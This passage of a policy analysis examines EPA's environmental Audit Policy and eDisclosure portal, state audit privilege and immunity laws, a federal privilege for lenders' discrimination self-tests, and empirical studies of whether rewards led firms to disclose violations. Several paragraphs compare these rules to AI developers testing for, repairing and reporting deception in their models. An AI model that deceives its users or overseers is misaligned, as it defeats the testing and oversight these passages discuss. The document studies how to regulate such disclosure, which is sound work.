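By 2015, firms were disclosing more violations than EPA could promptly resolve. The agency's *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015) introduced eDisclosure, a website that processes disclosures automatically. A firm reports the potential violation within 21 days of discovery, then certifies within 60 days of the report that it has corrected the violation and met the conditions. Firms disclosing possible crimes and new owners who want the special terms still deal with officials directly.

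The portal treats violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) differently from other violations. EPCRA requires firms to report the hazardous chemicals they hold and release. The EPA divides disclosures into two categories, and the portal sends a third response to firms that do not qualify.

| Disclosure | Automatic response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Category 1:** most EPCRA reporting violations that meet all the conditions | Notice of Determination | Resolves the violation with no civil penalty, if the disclosure was accurate and complete |
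| **Category 2:** violations of other laws, and EPCRA violations that do not fit Category 1 | Acknowledgement Letter | Confirms receipt and leaves eligibility undecided unless the EPA considers enforcement |
| Late disclosures, and those that do not meet the conditions | Ineligibility Letter | Gives no discount through the portal, though the record may later count as evidence of good faith |

Category 1 excludes failures to report a chemical release and violations that brought a significant economic benefit. EPA officials spot-check Category 1 disclosures and can revoke a notice that was based on false information. They screen Category 2 disclosures for serious concerns such as crimes and imminent hazards. Firms have 60 days to correct a Category 1 violation, with no extensions. For a Category 2 violation, a firm can take another 30 days without explanation and can request up to 180 days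 in total, but the EPA may later decide that the correction was too slow.

The agency limited Category 1 to EPCRA reporting partly because it could easily confirm compliance by checking whether the missing form had been filed. A firm that corrects an air or water violation falls into Category 2, where it gets a receipt and may never learn whether it qualified for the reduced penalty. The portal therefore gives the most certain reward for correcting the violations that are easiest to verify, rather than those that release pollution directly. An AI developer's repair of deception, which is also hard to verify, would resemble a Category 2 disclosure.

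Because an Acknowledgement Letter contains no decision, it also does not count as an earlier violation under the repeat-violations condition. A firm with only that letter could have the same violation a year later, disclose it again and still meet the condition.

Disclosures also became more public. Before 2015, the EPA generally withheld unresolved disclosures requested under freedom of information law. It now presumes that it will release them, and expects to do so fairly soon after receiving them. The agency argues that a firm whose violation is entirely in the past faces little risk of a lawsuit from private citizens, but this is less reassuring for a firm that is still fixing its violation.

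### Why so few denials for serious harm?

Between 1995 and 2020, firms disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, and the EPA denied relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. One case involved a release that forced a community to evacuate, and another involved an employee's death.

One possible explanation is that firms mostly disclosed minor violations. The EPA (2021) reported that more than half of the violations disclosed since 1995 concerned EPCRA reporting. These violations can matter in an emergency, when firefighters need to know what a building contains, but a late form seldom causes serious harm by itself.

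The EPA also interprets the exclusion narrowly. It does not treat every release of a pollutant as serious harm, and by 2000 it had never used the exclusion to deny relief.

Firms that expected to be refused may also not have applied. A company responsible for a deadly leak can see that it will not qualify, and the authorities probably know about the leak already. It has little reason to apply, so it never appears among the denials. Officials also had fewer occasions to refuse anyone after 2015, because under the portal they decide whether a Category 2 firm qualifies only if they consider enforcement.

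The low count therefore shows that the exclusion rarely changed the outcome for firms that applied. It does not show whether firms disclosed most of their serious violations, because it leaves out any they found and kept to themselves. In 2008 the EPA relaxed the exclusion for new owners, hoping they would report and correct significant violations, which suggests that it saw a drawback in denying reduced penalties for the most serious violations.

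### The policy in 2025 and 2026

The EPA's website listed the same incentives and conditions in June 2026 as in a copy from January 2021. The agency's page for new owners, updated on 17 March 2026, still describes the 2008 terms as an interim approach and gives disclosure totals only up to 2020.

The portal received between 499 and 622 disclosures a year in fiscal years 2016 to 2020, according to figures the EPA published in 2021. Winston & Strawn's summary gives an average of about 545 and reports a 75 percent increase since the portal's launch. The annual figures show no such growth after the launch, so the comparison is presumably with the years before it. The figures end too early to show how firms responded to changes in enforcement in 2025 and 2026.

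The policy's value to firms changes with the number of inspections, even if its text stays the same. Suppose the firm in the example has a 20 percent chance of being caught if it stays silent. Its expected fine is $92,000, so it saves money by paying $60,000 to settle. If the EPA halves its inspections, the chance falls to 10 percent and the expected fine to $46,000, so the firm does better by staying silent.

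In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, which the EPA cited when it revised the Audit Policy, more than 90 percent of the companies that audited said they did so partly to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. The survey is three decades old and relies on companies' own accounts of their motives, and it does not measure how much less they would audit if there were fewer inspections.

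Weaker enforcement would also make an Acknowledgement Letter less useful. The EPA promises a decision on the discount only if it considers enforcement, so when it brings fewer cases, more firms wait indefinitely with an admission on file that the public can request. Firms also have to consider that the agency could become stricter again while it can still bring a case.

New owners may respond less to a drop in inspections, since they have commercial reasons to find out what they bought. *Environmental Self Disclosure as a Transactional Risk Management Tool*, an article by the consultancy J.S. Held, presents disclosure as a way to settle a facility's value and divide the risk between buyer and seller. It advises companies to coordinate their approaches to the EPA and the Department of Justice, which issued its own corporate self-disclosure policy on 23 March 2026. State regulators can also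 bring cases under their own laws, and an EPA settlement does not resolve those claims. A firm's chance of being caught therefore depends partly on regulators and litigants outside the EPA's control.

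## Deciding what stays secret: state privilege and immunity laws

Under the Audit Policy, the EPA decides whether to ask for a firm's audit report and whether to reduce its penalty. From 1993, many state legislatures took these decisions away from their own regulators by writing audit privilege and penalty immunity into law. The statutes did not bind the EPA, which opposed them and used its power over state programmes to get many of them narrowed.

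### How the laws spread

Oregon passed its law in 1993, and three more states passed their own in 1994. Going by the dates in EPA's *State Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws & Self-Disclosure Laws and Policies*, eleven more followed in 1995, five in 1996, four in 1997 and two in 1998. Alaska's legislature overrode its governor's veto to pass its law, according to *Privilege by Design* (2022) by Hester, a law professor in Houston who has worked on audits and privilege disputes and favours a privilege. Legislators could start from a model bill, the *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, published by ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for the states.

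Most states combined privilege with immunity.

| Type of law | States that enacted one | Later repealed or lapsed, or never in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Audit privilege only | 4: Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Oregon | Illinois |
| Penalty immunity only | 3: Minnesota, New Jersey, Rhode Island | None |
| Both | 20, including Colorado, Michigan, Ohio and Texas | Arizona, Idaho, Montana, New Hampshire |

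Idaho's law expired in 1997, Montana's in 2001 and New Hampshire's in 2003. Illinois passed a separate law on penalty mitigation in 2004 and repealed its privilege in August 2005. Arizona's 2000 law never took effect because the legislature did not fund the programme. That leaves 22 of the 27 laws on the EPA's list, which records no change after July 2006.

Two more states have since passed such laws. In April 2019, Oklahoma's governor signed an act that provides both privilege and immunity (JD Supra, 2019). Louisiana followed in 2021 with weaker protection. According to the National Law Review, Louisiana keeps audit information confidential only until the state regulator makes a final decision on the case, and for no more than two years. That brings the total to 24 states, assuming no other state has dropped its law. Of these, 21 protect audit reports in some form.

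Louisiana also pauses the time limit for bringing a case, typically five years, while it considers a disclosure, according to the law firm Liskow. The pause can last up to two years and keeps a company from reporting a violation and then benefiting from the regulator's delay. In January 2026 the state amended its rules to define the date of discovery by what the owner had an objectively reasonable basis to believe, according to Liskow's *LDEQ Finalizes Regulations Amending the State's Voluntary Environmental Self-Audit Program* (2026). The Audit Policy uses a similar test.

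### What the Texas act protects

Texas passed its audit law in 1995. It extended the law to prospective buyers of a plant in 2013 and moved it into the state's health and safety code in 2017, according to the *Guide to the Audit Privilege Act*, a presentation by the state's environmental regulator, TCEQ. Firms use the law often. By Hester's figures, TCEQ received 2,421 notices of planned audits in 2019 and 839 disclosures of violations. The current text is the Texas Legislature's *Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2017).

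Suppose the plating plant with the unpermitted drain is in Texas and decides to audit its wastewater system. If it wants immunity, it must first tell a regulator which part of the plant it will audit, when it expects to start and what the audit will cover. This gives the regulator a dated record, so the plant cannot discover a violation by accident and later claim that an audit found it. The EPA requires no such notice. Texas requires it only for immunity, so a plant that gives no notice can still claim the privilege.

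The plant must finish the audit within a reasonable time, up to six months unless the regulator approves an extension. Without a limit, a firm could keep an audit open for years and treat everything its engineers wrote as part of it.

The act's privilege covers the whole audit report, including its analysis, its repair plan, and any interviews, field notes, photographs and laboratory results that the plant collected mainly for the audit. Opponents cannot obtain the report or use it as evidence in a civil or administrative case, and state inspectors may not ask for it during an inspection. An auditor who saw the discharge may testify about it but does not have to testify about the report.

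The act leaves some information open:

- records that the law requires the plant to collect, keep or report
- anything a regulator observes, samples or monitors for itself
- information from a source that took no part in preparing the report

If a permit requires the plant to measure its discharge every month, those measurements are not privileged, even if the auditors copy them into their report. But if the plant samples an unmonitored drain for the audit, the laboratory results are privileged. This protection is broader than Colorado's, which Norton interprets as leaving such facts open to regulators. The Texas inspector can still sample the river, but an outsider who wanted to repeat an AI developer's private tests would need access to the model, so a privilege this broad would hide more at an AI company than at a plating plant.

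The plant can show the report to its contractors or a prospective buyer without losing the privilege. It can also give the report to a government agency under a claim of confidentiality, and officials who then release it face penalties under the state's public records law.

If an opponent challenges the privilege, the plant must first show that it applies. The judge can then read the disputed part of the report in private, which lawyers call *in camera* review, and order its disclosure for any of these reasons:

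- The plant claimed the privilege for a fraudulent purpose.
- That part was never privileged, for instance because the law required the plant to keep the record.
- It shows a violation that the plant did not promptly start to correct, or did not pursue with reasonable diligence.

The opponent has to prove one of these without having read the report. A judge can see from the document that the plant knew about the drain in April, but may need other evidence to learn that nobody had fixed it by August. A firm that knowingly claims the privilege for open records risks court sanctions or a fine of up to $10,000. The fine alone is small next to the $280,000 the plating plant could owe.

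For immunity, the plant must report the violation promptly by certified mail, before a regulator starts investigating or detects it independently. It must also cooperate and correct the violation within a reasonable time. The act sets no fixed number of days for either step, except that a buyer has 45 days after the purchase to report what it found beforehand. Immunity doesn't cover violations that:

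- injured someone on the site, caused substantial harm beyond it, or created an imminent and substantial risk of serious harm
- the firm committed knowingly, or that form part of a pattern of disregard for the law
- produced a substantial economic benefit that gave the firm a clear advantage over its competitors

The plating plant would keep its $80,000 unless the regulator could show that the savings gave it such an advantage. The serious-harm exception applies only to immunity, so a firm could pay a penalty for a dangerous leak and still keep its engineers' explanation secret, provided it made prompt repairs.

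The act also excludes "a technical or remedial provision" from its definition of a penalty, so a regulator can order repairs even when immunity applies. If a law for AI developers copied that definition, an order to stop training until the developer had repaired its model would probably count as remedial, so immunity would not block it.

### The argument for privilege

Stensvaag's *The Fine Print of State Environmental Audit Privileges* (1997) summarises supporters' argument that firms will search harder for violations if they can rely on confidentiality, and that compliance will improve as a result. Opponents have disputed every step, starting with the claim that firms avoid audits because they fear their reports will be used against them.

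Hester's evidence for that fear comes from the 1995 Price Waterhouse survey. Among companies that did not audit, 20 percent said their main reason was fear that the information would be used against them. Twelve percent of firms said regulators had taken enforcement action against them using results they had volunteered. The fear therefore had some basis, but most companies that did not audit had another main reason. Hester also found no reported decision in which the EPA had used an audit protected by state law to support an enforcement action.

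Industry lawyers answer that an agency can abandon a policy at any time. Hester gives the example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which used BP's audits to identify violations at an Ohio refinery despite its own policy on self-audits. In 2010, OSHA sought fines of up to $3 million. An administrative judge later called this a "blatant contravention of its policy", but the case went ahead with lower fines.

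Even if firms do fear that their audit reports will be used against them, a privilege may not remove that fear. Hester acknowledges that a privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a plant must still answer truthfully if an opponent in a lawsuit asks whether its groundwater is contaminated. A firm that finds a violation through an audit and lets it continue may also be committing a crime that no privilege covers. Hester himself quotes the Supreme Court's warning that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all".

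Supporters also claim that protection leads to more audits. The Price Waterhouse survey concluded that companies would audit more if they were assured that regulators would not use the results to penalise them. But regulators can give that assurance through a promise about penalties, without making anything secret, so the finding supports immunity or mitigation at least as well as privilege. The EPA argues that privilege is unnecessary, and Hester concedes that the popularity of the agency's own policy, which grants no privilege, could support that view.

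Another argument for secrecy is that it deprives regulators of nothing, because firms would never write the reports without a privilege. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about therapists' notes in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Hester admits the claim is extremely hard to prove, since it depends on what firms would otherwise have done. It also doesn't apply to firms that would have audited anyway, because regulators lose access to those firms' reports without gaining any new audits.

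Prosecutors fear that audit privilege laws will deprive them of evidence of what a company knew. The EPA argues that these laws can stop a state from investigating "even the most serious environmental violations", and that they interfere with the public's right to know about hazards. Critics of Oklahoma's bill called it the "Pollution Secrecy Act", according to FOI Oklahoma's *Mother Earth's Guardian Angel or Corporate Greed's Satanic Shield?*, while its backers said it would encourage chemical and energy companies to make safety a core value. Public-interest groups in Louisiana feared that firms would hide small releases of pollution, but the National Law Review replied that firms must still report such releases if they violate a permit.

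The duty to correct partly answers these objections, because a Texas firm that ignores what it finds can lose the privilege, but only if someone suspects the problem and brings a challenge. Hester also writes that nearly two decades of these laws have not weakened enforcement. The source he cites dates from 1996, when the oldest of the laws was three years old, so it cannot support that claim.

### How the EPA pressed states to amend their laws

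Much US environmental law is federal, but states can run many of the programmes. To take over most permits and enforcement, a state applies to the EPA and shows that its rules are at least as strict as the federal ones and that it has enough power to enforce them. The EPA can refuse or withdraw approval if a state lacks this power, so it could object to audit laws that limited what a state regulator could do.

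The agency explained what it would look for in a memorandum to its regional offices. Herman, Perciasepe and colleagues, in *Statement of Principles*, wrote that a state with an immunity law should normally still be able to:

- order a firm to stop or correct a violation immediately and completely
- collect civil penalties for repeat violations, for serious harm or imminent danger, and where the firm gained a significant economic benefit
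- impose criminal penalties for wilful and knowing violations

The EPA required a state with a privilege law to be able to obtain the information needed for federal programmes, to keep the privilege out of criminal cases, and to preserve the public's right to information about violations. A state could satisfy the EPA by limiting immunity to minor violations or by excluding federal programmes from its law.

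Critics called this "delegation blackmail". According to Hester, the EPA never withdrew a state's programme because of its audit law, but the possibility was enough to make states change their laws. The EPA's list marks 22 of the 27 as having taken some step to meet its minimum requirements. Some amended their statutes, while others signed an agreement with the agency or relied on their attorney general's statement of what the law meant. Texas took its step in 1997, two years after passing the act. The act's current exceptions for serious harm, knowing violations and competitive advantage closely follow the EPA's conditions. Another EPA page, *Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws*, described the amended laws as "corrected".

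The EPA can also bring its own case when it thinks a state has been too lenient, a practice known as overfiling. A Colorado official testified in 1997 that the agency had done this to several companies that used the state's audit law and had threatened three others. State immunity therefore doesn't protect a firm from federal penalties. An AI developer could face the same problem if a state offered it immunity but a federal agency could still penalize it.

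### Why a state privilege may fail in federal court

Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal courts apply state privilege law only to claims and defences governed by state law. For claims under federal law, judges decide which privileges exist, using common-law principles "in the light of reason and experience". Many environmental lawsuits, including some by private groups, rely on federal statutes. A neighbour who sues in federal court may therefore be able to obtain a report that a Texas regulator cannot use.

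Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits* describes a federal Clean Air Act case in which the defendants claimed that the Texas act protected test reports on their air emissions and parts of their permit documents. The court accepted that the privilege existed under Texas law but, relying heavily on the EPA's opposition, held that Texas law did not create a similar privilege in federal court.

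Hester argues that federal judges should now recognise an audit privilege themselves. In *Jaffee*, the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy partly because all fifty states already had one. Hester says 46 states protect environmental audits in some way. That figure equals the 27 statutes plus the 19 state policies on the EPA's list, but four states appear in both groups, and five of the statutes have lapsed, been repealed or never taken effect. Many of the policies only reduce penalties. About 21 states protect the report itself, so the consensus is much weaker than it was for psychotherapy.

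Hester also argues that state law governs many environmental cases, because state programmes have largely replaced federal ones. In his view, a state's privilege should apply if the EPA sues only to enforce that state's rules. But he acknowledges that the agency typically relies on both federal and state law, and that courts disagree about which privilege applies in such cases. He found no case in which a federal court had excluded evidence from an environmental lawsuit solely because of a state privilege.

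### A federal privilege for lenders' self-tests

Congress can avoid this problem by creating a privilege itself, and in 1996 it did so for lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. Congress also created a matching privilege under the Fair Housing Act. The Federal Reserve Board (1997) wrote the first rules for the ECOA privilege, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now publishes them in *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*.

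A check counts as a self-test only if it is voluntary, is specifically designed to measure compliance with the ECOA, and creates information that the lender could not get from its loan files. Suppose a bank sends two testers with similar incomes and debts to a branch, one Black and one white, and the branch offers only the white tester a loan. The result is privileged because the bank could not have got it from its loan files. If the bank instead analyses 10,000 old applications and finds the same pattern, the analysis is not privileged. This rule prevents a lender from making existing evidence secret by studying it, but it also denies the privilege to an analysis that could reveal much more than a few branch visits.

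If a test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must identify the policy or practice that probably caused it, assess how far the problem extends, and act to remedy both cause and effect. These duties apply even if the applicants in the test were fictitious. If the test identifies a real applicant whose rights the lender probably violated, the lender must give that person appropriate relief, such as an offer of credit or compensation. It does not have to search old files for other victims. If someone challenges the privilege before the corrective action is complete, the lender needs at least a plan and a way to show progress.

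A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any of the results to an applicant, a government agency or the public. It also loses the privilege if it uses the results to defend itself against a charge of discrimination, or if it cannot produce records needed to decide whether the privilege applies. It can hire an outside consultant or fix the problem without losing the privilege. The lender cannot conceal the test's existence, dates, scope or method.

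| Question | Texas act | Lenders' privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Does it protect the results of voluntary tests? | Yes, if they are part of an audit | Yes, if the test creates new information |
| Does it protect an analysis of existing records? | Yes, though not records the law requires | No |
| Can the firm show the results to a regulator and keep the privilege? | Yes, under a claim of confidentiality | No |
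| Can opponents use the results to set a penalty after proving a violation? | The act has no such exception | Yes |
| Does it work in federal court? | A court refused to apply it in a Clean Air Act case | Yes, in cases under the ECOA |

This is a close precedent for testing an AI model, because both kinds of test present a decision-maker with invented cases to see how it behaves. Under the lenders' definition, a developer could keep the results of staged deception tests private, but not its records of how the model had treated real users. The developer would also have to look for the cause of any deception it found, which is harder than getting the model to pass the same test again.

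A lender that shows its test results to a regulator loses the privilege. That rule would be a poor one to copy because it rewards testing and repair but discourages reporting. A legislature that wanted AI developers to report deception could instead borrow the Texas rule, which lets a firm share its report with the government in confidence. It would still be useful to copy the lenders' rule that results can help set a penalty once an opponent has proved a violation, since this limits what the firm gains from secrecy.

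### Hester's proposal to test privileges

Hester argues that both sides of the audit debate have relied on untested assumptions about how firms respond to secrecy. He proposes that regulators and courts gather evidence before deciding how much protection to give. That protection could be weaker than a full privilege. For example, a court could protect audit reports as it protects lawyers' trial preparation, and order disclosure only if an opponent needed the information and could not get it elsewhere.

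He suggests that researchers use records agencies already hold to compare how often the same companies disclose violations under the EPA's policy and under a state law with different protection. They could also repeat the surveys of the 1990s, which nobody had updated. He also suggests experiments in which participants decide whether to disclose a violation in a scenario, without knowing what the researchers are studying. The researchers could vary the legal protection, the company's compliance history and the regulator's resources.

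Each method has limits. Companies choose which programme to use, so a difference in disclosure rates might reflect the violations they had found rather than the protection on offer. Surveys record what managers say they would do, and participants in a simulation do not risk their own company's money. Hester also mentions field experiments but does not explain how a regulator would give some firms more legal protection than others. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator could not learn much by assigning them different rules at random. It might learn more from simulations with those companies' lawyers and safety staff before writing a privilege into law.

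## Testing whether rewards led firms to find and disclose more

Regulators can count the violations that firms disclose, but they rarely know how many audits firms carry out or how many violations nobody has found. They therefore cannot tell from disclosures alone whether a reward led firms to search harder. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to find out by surveying managers and analysing the EPA's enforcement records.

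### What a count of disclosures leaves out

The number of disclosures depends on how many violations firms commit, how many of those they find, and how many of those they report. Suppose that firms in one state disclose 50 violations a year, and that the figure doubles after the legislature passes an audit law. At least three explanations fit:

| | Violations committed | Found by firms | Disclosed |
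|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| After: firms search more | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| After: firms are more candid | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| After: firms commit more violations | 2,000 | 400 | 100 |

The regulator sees only the last column, which is the same in all three cases. A reward could also succeed without producing any disclosures. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, points out that some firms may audit more and fix what they find without telling anyone, so disclosures alone cannot measure a policy's effect.

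In the late 1990s the National Conference of State Legislatures, which provides research and training to state lawmakers, questioned environmental agencies and attorneys general's offices in 28 states. Most officials did not know how much firms audited, so they could not say whether their laws had made a difference. A legislature that rewards AI developers could avoid this gap by requiring them to report how many tests for deception they run, including those that find nothing.

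### The state legislatures' survey

The NCSL also surveyed firms, interviewing environmental managers at 988 manufacturing facilities, all of which reported their toxic releases to the EPA and held at least one major environmental permit. It compared eleven states with audit laws, nine with audit policies and fifteen with neither. It included only laws and policies that had been in place for at least two years, so that firms had time to respond.

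| Share of facilities | States with a law | States with a policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit (auditing facilities only) | 28% | 29% | 29% |

Auditing rose slightly everywhere, and least in the states with audit laws, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Disclosure rates were almost identical. Among managers who knew their state had an audit law, 62 percent thought it had not affected their company's audits and 27 percent thought it had a minor effect.

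Stoner and Miller (1999) presented these results in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws Have No Impact* and concluded that the promised benefits of the laws "simply do not exist". Both worked in the EPA's enforcement office. The EPA had opposed the laws for years and had paid for the survey, although they write that it did not design the questions, carry out the interviews or prepare the report.

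Hester, who favours a privilege, wrote in 2022 that there were still no comprehensive data on whether privileges encourage good behaviour or obstruct enforcement. The survey does not settle the question, partly because it could have missed a small effect. If its three groups were about the same size, a gap between two of them had to reach roughly six percentage points for auditing, or eight for disclosure, to be statistically significant. The disclosure question also covered whether a facility had *ever* disclosed a violation, so the answers included disclosures from before the laws existed.

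Only 41 percent of the facilities approached took part, and those that audited may have been more willing to answer. About four in five participants already audited, which left little room for a law to increase auditing. Small firms, which might have had more reason to start auditing, were largely missing because the NCSL chose facilities with major permits.

The survey also could not test privilege by itself, because all eleven states with laws offered penalty immunity and nearly all combined it with a privilege. It could not test the EPA's Audit Policy either, because the policy applied in every state. It compared firms that had both state protection and the federal penalty discount with firms that had only the discount. The results are therefore evidence that the state laws added little for large manufacturers, but they do not show that reduced penalties have no effect.

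The managers' reasons for not auditing are harder to interpret. Stoner and Miller rank having few compliance problems first and the fear that regulators or litigants would use an audit report second. But in states with laws, 47 percent of non-auditing facilities called the fear very important, compared with 39 percent for having few problems. The share that called the fear very important was 57 percent in states with neither a law nor a policy, and 36 percent in states with a policy. These shares come from only about 200 facilities across all three groups, so they are weak evidence that the laws reassured managers.

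### Mostly paperwork

The EPA cited the thousands of facilities using the Audit Policy as evidence of its success. Pfaff and Sanchirico objected that any amount of disclosure looks like a success when compared with none. Their 2004 study compared the violations firms disclosed with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. They obtained the files of 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations. They then sorted the violations into the EPA's categories. The comparison group contained 17,338 administrative cases and 1,053 court cases from the same years.

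Failures to report, notify or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations, compared with 17.0 percent of those found through ordinary enforcement. Breaches of one EPCRA notification requirement made up 58 percent of the disclosed violations and almost none of those found through ordinary enforcement. Violations of the Clean Water Act made up 26 percent of violations in the administrative cases but less than 7 percent of the disclosed ones.

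Reporting failures still made up more than 70 percent of violations when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case. They checked this because a few very large disclosures could have produced the pattern. Three cases accounted for nearly half of all the disclosed violations. In one of them, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations, 511 of which were failures to tell authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

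A reporting failure can be more serious than a small leak, so they also compared the fines the EPA proposed before any discount. These averaged $5,674 per disclosed violation, $17,800 in administrative cases and $527,236 in court cases. Under most laws, the average fine was also lower for disclosed violations than for administrative ones.

The comparison is limited because inspectors do not look equally hard for every kind of violation. If most violations were paperwork failures and inspectors concentrated on pollution, the figures would look much the same even if firms disclosed everything they found. Pfaff and Sanchirico used the violations inspectors found as their benchmark because these indicate which violations the EPA considers important. Their results show that firms rarely disclosed violations of that kind, but do not show whether firms had found them and chosen not to disclose them.

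One of the two main explanations they considered is that firms disclose minor violations as "red herrings", to satisfy the regulator and make an inspection less likely while hiding something serious.

The other explanation is that the discount favours reporting paperwork violations, because firms still owe the economic benefit and failing to file a form usually saves them very little. Let F be the total fine, x the share of it that is gravity-based, and p the chance that the regulator finds the violation anyway. A firm that reports pays (1 − x)F, and a firm that stays silent expects to pay pF. Reporting is cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p, whatever the size of the fine.

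GTE's economic benefit was $52,264, and its gravity-based penalty would have been $2.38 million, or about 98 percent of the total penalty. Reporting therefore saved GTE money if its chance of being caught was above about 2 percent. For the plating plant with the unpermitted drain, that threshold was about 29 percent. The policy therefore gave GTE a much stronger financial incentive to disclose.

Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test either explanation properly. Apart from GTE, they knew the economic benefit in only seven of the disclosed cases. It was 2 percent or less of the fine in five of these, as the second explanation predicts, but they had no comparable figures for violations that firms kept to themselves. They also suggest that paperwork failures may be cheaper to find, and that firms may avoid disclosing emissions because private parties could sue over the harm.

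The explanations call for different remedies. If firms are using red herrings, the regulator should not let a disclosure affect its decision to inspect. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose that the EPA announce such a rule in selected areas and see whether disclosures change. If the discount is the cause, the regulator would have to waive some of the economic benefit as well, which would weaken deterrence.

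None of this measures how much firms searched. Pfaff and Sanchirico thought the EPA probably never learned of many audits, and without the total number of audits they could not calculate how many serious violations the average audit finds.

### Inspections and the decision to disclose

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, used a comprehensive data set on use of the Audit Policy to examine how enforcement influenced whether facilities disclosed violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. The working-paper version, *Turning Themselves In*, adds that larger facilities disclosed more. It also reports some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but no evidence that privilege did.

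A later paper, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), concludes from this work that regulators must spend heavily on enforcement to get firms to police themselves. This spending reduces the savings that Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts from self-reporting.

Stafford studied about 631,000 facilities that handled hazardous waste, of which only 325 disclosed a violation of any environmental law to the EPA in 2001. Facilities that regulators had inspected in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose. Those with no inspections in that period were less likely to, and they made up almost 90 percent of the total, which may help explain why so few facilities came forward.

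Inspected facilities may disclose more because they have more violations, rather than because they were inspected. Regulators tend to visit facilities where they expect problems. Stafford warns that her analysis does not account for whether a facility had a violation. The doubled disclosures in the hypothetical state present the same difficulty.

Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, reached the opposite conclusion. He compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy in the two years to September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used it and that regulators had caught breaking an environmental law. He found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the policy, and concluded that regulators could do relatively little to encourage it. He also found that large companies used the policy more, and that they mostly used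 it for violations of reporting requirements.

The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Companies that regulators have caught probably receive more inspections than most. If both groups were inspected often, comparing them could miss the effect of inspections. An earlier study by Stretesky and Gabriel (2005), which Toffel and Short summarise, also used companies that regulators had caught as the comparison group, but measured inspections across whole industries and regions. It found that companies in the heavily inspected ones were more likely to disclose Clean Air Act violations.

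Two EPA campaigns suggest that combining a reward with a direct threat can lead firms to disclose violations. In one, according to Stoner and Miller, the agency wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest in 1996. It offered them reduced penalties if they audited themselves and said it would inspect mills like theirs in 1997. Twelve companies disclosed violations, and none paid the EPA a penalty.

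The EPA offered rock-crushing companies in Missouri a much lower penalty than usual if they admitted within three months that they had not tested their emissions. Forty-five companies reported violations at 70 plants and paid an average of about $20,000 each. The agency then pursued companies that had not come forward and settled the last of those cases for about $400,000.

These response rates are far higher than any in Stafford's data. But the EPA also gave the steel mills auditing materials and a workshop, and Stoner and Miller describe no comparable group that received the offer without the threat. The campaigns show that the combination can work in an industry with few companies, but not how much each part contributed.

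### Do firms that disclose face fewer inspections?

If regulators inspect firms less after a disclosure, firms have another reason to disclose, and the red-herring explanation becomes more plausible. The EPA does not promise fewer inspections, but it has said it may treat facilities with good compliance records as a lower priority.

Stafford tested whether a disclosure in 2001 reduced a facility's chance of inspection in 2002. The facilities that disclose tend to be the ones regulators already watch, so simply comparing them with other facilities would be misleading. She therefore estimated the firm's decision to disclose and the regulator's decision to inspect together. To separate the two decisions, she assumed that a state immunity law affects whether a firm discloses but not whether a regulator inspects it. The table gives her estimates for a representative facility of each kind.

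| Facility's record, 1997–2001 | Chance of inspection without a disclosure | Chance after a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No detected violations | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one detected violation | 15.33% | 0.08% |

Across all facilities, a disclosure reduced the chance of inspection by four-fifths on average. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on an assumption about immunity laws and on only 325 disclosing facilities. The effect was similar but less certain among facilities that generate large amounts of hazardous waste.

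Facilities with poor records gained most, because they had the most inspections to avoid. Stafford warned that a firm could disclose a minor violation and then use the "enforcement holiday" to commit worse ones. She thought the danger was small while so few firms disclosed, but would grow if the EPA advertised the benefit. In a theoretical paper, Stafford (2008) shows that such leniency can increase auditing but can also replace deliberate compliance.

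In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined the same question under the Clean Air Act and found a different pattern. They found strong evidence that regulators reduced their scrutiny of disclosing facilities with clean records, but no significant reduction for those with poor records. The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), again reports that regulators moved enforcement resources away from firms that disclosed.

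Both sets of results show that disclosure usually led to fewer inspections, but they differ on which firms benefited. Toffel and Short's results suggest that regulators were cautious about the firms most likely to abuse their trust, while Stafford's suggest that those firms received the largest reward. The studies cover different programmes, and air regulators may have responded to disclosures differently from hazardous-waste regulators.

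### Separating the rewards from the threat

The evidence for privilege is the weakest. Neither Stafford nor Short and Toffel found that it increased disclosure, but disclosure is a poor test because privilege protects a firm's audit report whether or not the firm discloses anything. A better test is whether firms audit more. Only the NCSL's survey addressed this, and it found no difference, although it could have missed a modest one.

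Immunity has somewhat better support. Stafford estimates that a state immunity law roughly doubled a representative facility's chance of disclosing, from about 2 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000. The NCSL could not have detected such a small change. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when Stafford looked only at large waste generators, which more closely resemble the NCSL's large manufacturers. Even if the effect is real, firms may have disclosed more of the violations they already knew about rather than searched more for new ones.

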